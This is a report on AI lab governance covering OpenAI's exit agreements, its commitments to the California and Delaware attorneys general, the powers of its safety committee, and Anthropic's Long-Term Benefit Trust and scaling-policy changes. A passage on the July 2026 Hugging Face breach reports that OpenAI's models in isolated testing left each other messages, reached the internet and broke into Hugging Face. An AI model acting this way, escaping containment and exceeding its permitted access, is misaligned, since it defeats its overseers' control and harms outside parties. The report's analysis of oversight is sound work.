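In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Willison. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported.

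Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly, and that he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by the exit agreement. Few people could afford to do this.

Altman responded on X on May 18, writing, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have," and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company. He said OpenAI was already correcting its exit paperwork and invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him.

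Four days later Vox published some of the documents. One set, dated April 10, 2023, and signed by Altman, established the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Several passages in it gave the company almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing staff 60 days to sign away their legal claims against the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing staff had only seven days to understand a long legal agreement and decide whether to risk losing their equity.

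In a message to employees, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before he wrote. He said the long delay "is on me," a line Hasnain quotes from Vox's report. Some managers therefore probably knew about the problem before Vox's first story appeared.

Altman's signature on the incorporation papers makes his claim of ignorance harder to believe but does not disprove it. Gizmodo went a little too far in concluding that the documents suggested he had known too. Chief executives sign long incorporation papers drafted by their lawyers, and many do not read every clause. His words are also ambiguous, since "this" could refer to the provision itself or to the practice of using it to pressure people who were leaving. Still, he had the chance to learn about the provision and was responsible for approving it. Kwon had less of an excuse,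 because the letter he signed stated the threat in one plain sentence.

A court might not have enforced the exit agreements, because OpenAI was offering former employees only equity they had already earned. But the threat of losing that equity could still discourage them from speaking out. If OpenAI took it back, they would have had to sue a company with far more money for lawyers. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but former employees who did not know this had little reason to feel reassured.

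OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement terms later that month. Directors could have discovered the terms years earlier by asking for a copy of the standard exit letter. They had good reason to ask, because people who have just left a company are often the best source of information that its executives do not control.

### What each kind of evidence could settle

The dispute over the exit agreements moved fastest of the three. Journalists checked Altman's statement against signed documents within four days, and the company changed its terms. They could check it because the dispute was about what the documents contained, and anyone could read them. Leaked documents can be incomplete because the leaker chooses which pages to pass on, and even a complete set would not have shown what Altman had read or remembered.

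Settling the dispute over compute also required company records, but nobody leaked the quarterly budgets. Without them, the staff accounts established that something had gone wrong but could not show the extent of the problem. WilmerHale had better access than any journalist, and its lawyers may have resolved every factual question about the firing, but the public had to take the result on trust.

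The exit agreements also affected the other two disputes. Some of Kahn's sources told him they feared losing their equity, so readers could not judge who they were or what they had seen firsthand. WilmerHale conducted its interviews while the terms were still in force. OpenAI thanked its employees and its current and former directors for cooperating with the review, but did not mention former employees as a group. They may have been among the "other pertinent witnesses," but anyone who had signed an exit agreement had a reason to be cautious with lawyers working for OpenAI. The new hotline was for current employees and contractors, not former employees.

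In July 2025, a magistrate judge in Musk's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Musk later asked the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, and that jurors might defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026).

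The judge largely agreed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that letting OpenAI support its case with the review would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself." She did not rule on whether WilmerHale's conclusions were right.

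The same order excluded posts from May 17, 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he left. The order does not name him, but the date and description match Leike's posts. The judge ruled that the posts were hearsay, which means out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. Musk argued that he was instead offering them to show that he had not sued too late, but she found them irrelevant to that question because he had already hired lawyers to investigate his claims in 2023.

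## OpenAI's written undertakings to two attorneys general, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's early safety promises included pledges to step aside for a rival and to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment. OpenAI could reinterpret or drop these promises, and almost nobody outside the company could object in court. In October 2025, it made new promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could object in court, because it wanted to change its legal structure and needed them not to sue.

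### Why the attorneys general had a say

Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI planned to turn it into a public benefit corporation with shares for investors. The nonprofit would exchange its rights over the business, which were charitable assets, for stock. If it gave up too much money or control, an attorney general would usually be responsible for objecting.

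Delaware had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California relied on its charity supervision law, which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state, according to the opening recitals of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Neither attorney general formally approved the deal. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a "statement of no objection," and California's Rob Bonta said "we will not be in court opposing" the plan, in a statement carried by TipRanks.

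OpenAI's restructuring plan changed a great deal while the two attorneys general were reviewing it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares in the company but no longer control it. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware's announcement of the final deal, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, presents this revision as a response to pressure from the attorneys general. That pressure was probably not the only cause, since Elon Musk was also challenging the restructuring in court.

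Jennings examined whether the profit motive would dilute the safety mission, whether the nonprofit would keep control and whether it would get a fair deal, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. OpenAI's agreement with California is dated October 27, 2025, and the company completed the recapitalization the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, now called OpenAI Group PBC. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

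### Control of the company's board

California's terms are in a memorandum that both sides signed, and Delaware's are in Jennings's statement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had criticized the restructuring, compared the two documents and found that nearly every California term on governance has a Delaware counterpart.

The foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, as long as it holds its special Class N shares. In California's text, "sole" applies only to appointing directors, so other stockholders might have some power to remove them. Mondaq summarizes Delaware's version as giving the foundation exclusive authority over both. Even if other stockholders could remove a director, the foundation would choose the replacement.

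The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for some acquisitions, issue new shares that can vote on directors. That restriction will matter if OpenAI lists its shares on a stock exchange, which its finance chief has told staff will happen in 2027 or sooner. But the foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and with them its control of the company. The memorandum gives the attorney general advance notice of a change of control but no power to veto it.

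### A safety decision without stockholders

In its most unusual promise, OpenAI agreed to put a rule in its charter that the board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation who accepts some extra danger for the sake of revenue may be doing the job properly, but the same reasoning would violate OpenAI's charter.

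Not For Private Gain considers this the most important concession, but it would be hard to enforce. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, and most decisions to release a model are partly commercial. Even where the rule applies, a director who wants an early release can give a reason based on the mission, for example that people benefit from the model or that OpenAI has to stay at the cutting edge to influence how others build AI.

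OpenAI also agreed to publish the 2018 charter as the principles it would use to carry out the mission. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left out the charter's promise to stop competing, but in September Not For Private Gain found the charter still on the company's website with that promise in it. OpenAI now has a duty to an attorney general to display the promise, but it is much less clear whether the company also has a duty to keep it.

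### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the foundation, not the company. A committee of one corporation cannot normally give orders to another corporation, so OpenAI promised that the foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of September 15, 2024, which sets out the committee's authority.

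The memorandum is more specific about releases. The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models," even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Jennings described the same power in Delaware.

OpenAI agreed that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this authority, and in the same paragraph agreed to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. If OpenAI wanted to narrow the power, it could argue that it owed only notice. The attorney general could argue more persuasively that the first commitment sets a minimum and the notice duty covers changes that leave the minimum intact. No court has had to choose between these readings.

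The SSC's power is in addition to the process in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the SSC oversees. On a plain reading of the framework, a release goes ahead unless the SSC intervenes, whereas an approval right suggests that the company must wait for the SSC's consent. The difference matters in the earlier example, where the chief executive releases a model while the Safety Advisory Group is still reviewing it, as the framework allows. If the unpublished contract requires the SSC's consent to each release, the chief executive has put the company in breach of its contract with the foundation. If the contract only lets the SSC object, there is no breach until it does.

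The best evidence of how this works in practice is the testimony that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, gave in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as describing "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He added that the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review," which also caused delays, and that it had met no pushback. His mention of a final review suggests that at least some releases wait for the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why.

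The framework was out of date. OpenAI had planned to review it at least once a year but had not revised it since April 2025. In September 2026 the text still did not mention that OpenAI had become two organizations or that the SSC could halt a release. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, so OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level.

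### Notice, duration and remedies

The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's version does not require notice of a headquarters move. In California, the notice does not count as filed until it includes all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction at the foundation's expense. Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must do so every quarter.

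These terms are good for detecting a change in who controls OpenAI but weaker for detecting a dangerous model. OpenAI did not specifically agree to tell the attorney general about a coming release, a failed safety test, a security breach or a decision by the SSC. It did promise "timely information about its operations" before the regular meetings, and an attorney general could reasonably use that promise to ask for all these things. But the SSC, which can stop a release, is not one of the bodies that must be available to meet.

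The California memorandum has no end date, and both parties must agree in writing to terminate it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalties, so after a breach the attorney general would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The attorney general could also argue that the promise not to object no longer holds, since it was conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. A court might well refuse to undo the recapitalization years later, after thousands of people had bought or earned shares.

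The memorandum excludes any "other understandings, oral or otherwise," so a promise that an OpenAI executive made during negotiations doesn't bind the company unless it is also in the text. A false statement of fact may still have legal consequences, because the attorney general relied on the information OpenAI supplied and reserved all legal rights.

### What reaches the committee only through management

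Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the directors receive. This access doesn't help if management tells the directors too little. Test results, the advisory group's recommendations, monitoring records and reports of security incidents all come from people who work for the chief executive.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 showed how early such information can get lost. OpenAI's models were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call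 staff decided the test did not need to stop. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the immediate faults and testing resumed, and within days the models had broken into Hugging Face.

If the leaders in charge of the response lacked this information, the SSC, a committee of part-time directors, probably lacked it too. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The committee had the authority to demand stronger safeguards in June, but it would have needed to know that the existing ones were failing.

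The SSC's documented role began after the breach. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee." METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, also investigated the models' behavior and published their own report, which gave the SSC an account that management had not written. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has not said publicly whether any of those rules require staff to alert the SSC.

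The committee could reduce its dependence on management by hiring its own experts. The memorandum helps by requiring the company to supply the foundation with staff, technology and other support free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation's announced hires worked mostly on grants and general operations. Borrowing company employees would only partly solve the problem, because they would return to jobs under the executives whose work they had checked.

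### Eleven directors, two of them separate

In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nine included Sam Altman and two directors who had joined both boards in July, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The company's board itself decides whether a director with such ties counts as independent.

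OpenAI had promised both states that within a year, by late October, a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He kept his government post as an adviser and agreed to recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

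The appointment satisfies Delaware's requirement of at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the SSC's chair (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where "NFP" is the nonprofit. A very literal reading of "current" could require someone who was already a director in 2025, which would serve no obvious purpose.

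Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote, because he and Kolter can both read a technical safety report and see what is missing from it. The board that fired Altman had deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert.

Only two of the foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. Removing a company director takes six votes at a full meeting of the foundation's board, so these two would have to persuade at least four people who sit on both boards to vote against a colleague or themselves. The overlap has some advantages. Directors who attend company meetings hear about problems firsthand, and a wholly separate board might know even less than the SSC does. But the overlap becomes a serious problem when the foundation needs to judge whether the company's directors have done their job, because nine of the eleven would be assessing their own decisions.

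### The pause of August 2026

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for its hacking ability, was the first major test of these arrangements. That summer, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 and announced the Critical rating on September 1, so the rating itself cannot have caused the pause.

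After the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would stop Astra work that did not meet a new security standard. On August 18, it confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that smaller runs had resumed while the largest remained on hold.

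OpenAI's own documents show who took these decisions only in part.

| Date of document | What OpenAI reported | Who decided | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | A review of the Hugging Face breach | "We" | Oversight of the review |
| August 7 | A pause in Astra work below the new security standard | "We" | Not mentioned |
| August 18 | The largest planned run on hold | "We" | Not mentioned |
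| August 26 | The same run still on hold | "We" | Not mentioned |
| September 1 | The run restarted; Astra rated Critical | "We" | Not mentioned |
| September 3 | Astra's public release | "OpenAI leadership," after the advisory group's recommendation | Not mentioned in the account of the decision |

The last two entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. In the system card, OpenAI says that an internal report on safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The Preparedness Framework assigns that decision to Altman or someone he designates, but OpenAI did not name who made it.

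Management most likely ordered the pause as well. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. The company acted before it was sure the model had reached the threshold, which was more cautious than waiting for a final rating.

The SSC may have approved each step in private, or even insisted on the pause, or it may have heard about the decisions afterward. If the committee had played a large part, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since that would have reassured both attorneys general, and OpenAI had mentioned the committee in July. But companies often leave routine approvals out of public announcements, so the omission is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing.

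The pause also exposed a gap in the California memorandum. The SSC has explicit authority to halt a model's release, but OpenAI had stopped a training run. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment," and its approval right probably extends to training, but the parties did not state this explicitly. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing and mainly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it.

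### Who could make the committee act

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that the attorneys general helped reverse a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and that OpenAI cannot on its own cancel its agreement with California. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in October 2025 because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit." Kolter has since testified about two formal delays, which answers part of that objection. OpenAI also appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline, and the foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states in its announcement. If OpenAI regarded the undertakings as a formality, it could have chosen someone less likely to cause it trouble.

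The August pause is weaker evidence for this view than it might seem. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Accepting these burdens is equally consistent with a board that puts the mission first and with self-interest, because a second breach would have been disastrous for a company preparing to go public.

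Critics argue that the oversight depends entirely on the people involved. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role, but his description leaves out the nonprofit's power to halt the company's releases.

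Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission, citing the Hugging Face breach among other incidents. To prove a violation, an attorney general would need evidence, such as minutes or messages, that a director put profit ahead of safety, and the breach shows only that OpenAI's safeguards failed.

The critics have a stronger case about the committee itself. OpenAI promised that the SSC would have the power to halt a release, but did not promise that the committee would ever use it. If the members read a worrying report and let the release go ahead, OpenAI has kept its promise to both states. An attorney general could still sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duties to the charity, but would have to prove more than a mistake, as stockholders must when they bring oversight claims.

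The undertakings therefore make the committee's structure enforceable but leave the use of its powers largely voluntary. A court could stop OpenAI from abolishing the committee, moving it into the company or giving Kolter's seat to a company director. But the decision to stop a model belongs to directors who must be willing to overrule management and who rely mostly on management for information. An attorney general can make the committee's oversight harder to neglect by regularly asking what it saw and did. The committee's August minutes would be a good place to start, but neither state has to request them, and California's memorandum does not require the attorney general to publish the answer.

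## Anthropic's safety policy and its disputed early assurances, 2021 to early 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Some people whose funding or approval they sought worried that another well-funded laboratory would speed up the race to build powerful AI. Several of them say that Anthropic's leaders or staff assured them orally that the company would not push the frontier, which roughly meant that it would not release models clearly better than its rivals'. In September 2023 Anthropic also promised in writing, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to pause work on more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

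### What people heard about the frontier

The dispute over the spoken assurance began in March 2024, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models and announced that they set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks." A comment on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an online post defending the company, contrasted this with an account from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Anthropic investor. After talking to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Moskovitz had believed that there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch."

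The writer Gwern then described his own conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He had understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to move first. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a third account, from Ruben Bloom, who works on the online forum LessWrong. Bloom said Anthropic employees told him in 2022, as a reason to worry less, that the company "commits to not push the frontier."

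Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who later joined Anthropic, remembers the company's position differently. When he was trying to understand its strategy from outside, he never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He thought it planned to time its releases carefully and to improve its models for the sake of safety research.

Moskovitz and Gwern report what Amodei told them directly, while Bloom reports what employees told him, and they may have been repeating a simplified version of the plan. Gwern spoke up after Moskovitz's account had become public, which might have influenced his memory. Still, it is unlikely that all three invented the same general idea.

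The written evidence is thin. Another comment on *Anthropic AI made the right call* said that senior staff had given people this impression in private, "although nobody has quotes." A later post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, acknowledged that the assurance was "not a hard public commitment" and complained that Anthropic had still not clarified whether it considered itself bound. According to thezvi, people who objected were later told that the company had never promised this. None of these accounts includes Amodei's version of the conversations.

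It is therefore impossible to establish his exact words, or whether he was making a promise or describing a plan he felt free to change. It is also unclear whether he told everyone the same thing, because the three accounts describe different limits. Moskovitz's version covers only launches and allows small advances, Gwern's allows unlimited research but no leading product, and Bloom's has no stated exceptions.

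Whether Claude 3 broke the assurance depends on which version is used. Anthropic announced that Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, outperformed its peers on most common tests, which would have broken the assurance Gwern described. Under Moskovitz's version, the answer depends on the word "meaningfully," and some people who were unhappy with Anthropic thought Claude 3 had barely moved the frontier, if at all. There was less room for argument by April 2026, when thezvi considered Anthropic's models "very clearly the frontier."

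Critics also compared the assurance with a pitch to investors, in which Anthropic reportedly predicted that the leading developers would soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The two statements are compatible, because a company could keep its best models private, or stay level with OpenAI while both left newcomers behind. It therefore does not follow, as some critics concluded, that Amodei must have misled either Moskovitz or the investors. But investors would normally want to know if a company had promised never to sell the best product, and it is unclear whether Anthropic told them.

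Most courts would find "meaningfully advance" too vague to enforce, even if no later investment agreement had excluded spoken promises. Anthropic's directors were better placed than a court because, if they knew of the assurance, they could have asked Amodei to write it down, define the frontier and say who could approve an exception.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic gave a separate group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a say in choosing its directors. Anthropic says it designed the Trust to help directors balance profit and the public benefit at "key junctures," when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The Trust has five seats for trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

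The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only the trustees hold and which let them elect some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees could at first choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board has since grown to seven. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell on the board. The other three directors are Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi.

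The founders helped choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker. Since then, the existing trustees have chosen new ones "in consultation with Anthropic," in the company's words. This keeps ordinary investors from filling the Trust with their allies. It also means the trustees answer to nobody outside the group, and the company they are supposed to watch is consulted on their successors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

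*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a more basic doubt. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, but Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The post claimed only that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust had power. Some of the details came out with the listing in November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports from the prospectus that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

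The power to choose directors is slow to use. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would usually have to persuade the board, or replace directors and wait for the new ones to instruct management. To do either in time, they would need to know about the danger before the release. Their rights to information therefore matter as much as their votes, and many of the published rights are in the RSP.

### A written promise to pause

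The RSP covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic's announcement of the first version, reprinted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, gave two examples: terrorists or governments using a model to create biological weapons, and a model causing destruction by acting on its own. Unlike the assurance about the frontier, the policy had a published, dated text and a procedure for changing it.

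Under the original RSP's if-then commitments, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model reached a specified level, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place before going further. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

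Anthropic's activation of the ASL-3 safeguards is the best example of the policy working. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest model would give little help to a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. It activated the safeguards as a precaution, even though it also lacked strong evidence that the danger was high. They included classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

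Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that many teams had to cooperate, including some that had other priorities or had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. A public goal made it harder for any of them to neglect the work. He was describing his own employer's success, but his explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on anyone being able to sue to enforce the policy.

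The promise also had exceptions, and GovAI traced how one of them grew. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

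Anthropic could also amend the safeguards themselves. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it changed the standard so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change, in its list of past changes, on the grounds that the main biological danger came from many users getting around a model's protections and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it took effect.

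### What reaches the directors and trustees

Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The trustees can therefore advise against a change but not veto it, although they could later replace directors who ignored them. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

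The original policy called for Anthropic's board to approve the company's safety tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this step in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

Since February 2026, directors' main source of information under the policy has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Staff experts write it, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy requires them to send the decision, the report and the reviewers' feedback to the board and the Trust only after they have decided.

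The internal feedback is valuable because it shows directors objections that the final report may have played down. The timing is less helpful, because directors normally learn of decisions after management has made them, and a model released between two reports may reach the public before they receive a full assessment of it. For such models, Anthropic promised only to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the last report's analysis, and only if the model is significantly more capable.

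The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument. GovAI says this rule covers decisions that rest partly on that argument, but the policy applies it only when the argument plays "a major role." Management writes the report, so it will usually be the first to judge how large that role is.

Employees can bypass the reports by using a channel for complaints about breaches of the policy. They can complain anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all complaints, confirmed or not, and must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from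 raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists, both of which OpenAI's old exit agreements prohibited.

This gives directors a much better chance of hearing bad news than OpenAI's board had in 2022, when one director learned in a hallway that a review had been missed. But the company investigates the complaints itself, and directors get the prompt warning only if it finds a complaint to be true. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who sits on the board with his sister.

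In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2 of the policy requires regular briefings for the trustees and lets them request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic rewrote the entire document and separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

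| Subject | Before the revision | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep risk acceptable, subject to the exception for rivals | Delays promised only under two conditions that depend on competitors |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with stricter ones to follow for more capable models | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do; stricter ones are a recommendation to the industry |
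| Theft of models by governments | Much stronger security once models reached higher danger levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that speed up AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no promise of such a case |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements tied to danger levels | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
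| Public assessment of risk | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports that also cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead |

Anthropic withdrew promises about models it had not yet built, but did not weaken its existing safeguards. GovAI also noticed that the policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic had not explained why.

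The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument and that Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

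Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals, one careful and one careless, are each a few months from building such a model. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the careless rival has no strong safety argument. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it clarified in April, but these promises would not require it to. People most feared that companies would cut corners in this situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor.

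The policy required that the board approve any changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's announcement did not say how the directors had voted or what the trustees had advised, and it is not publicly known whether any director or trustee objected. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took "significant responsibility" for it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to study the most advanced models. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective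 regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic gave two further reasons in its announcement. The tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger level would persuade governments to act, but uncertain results were unlikely to do that.

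The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

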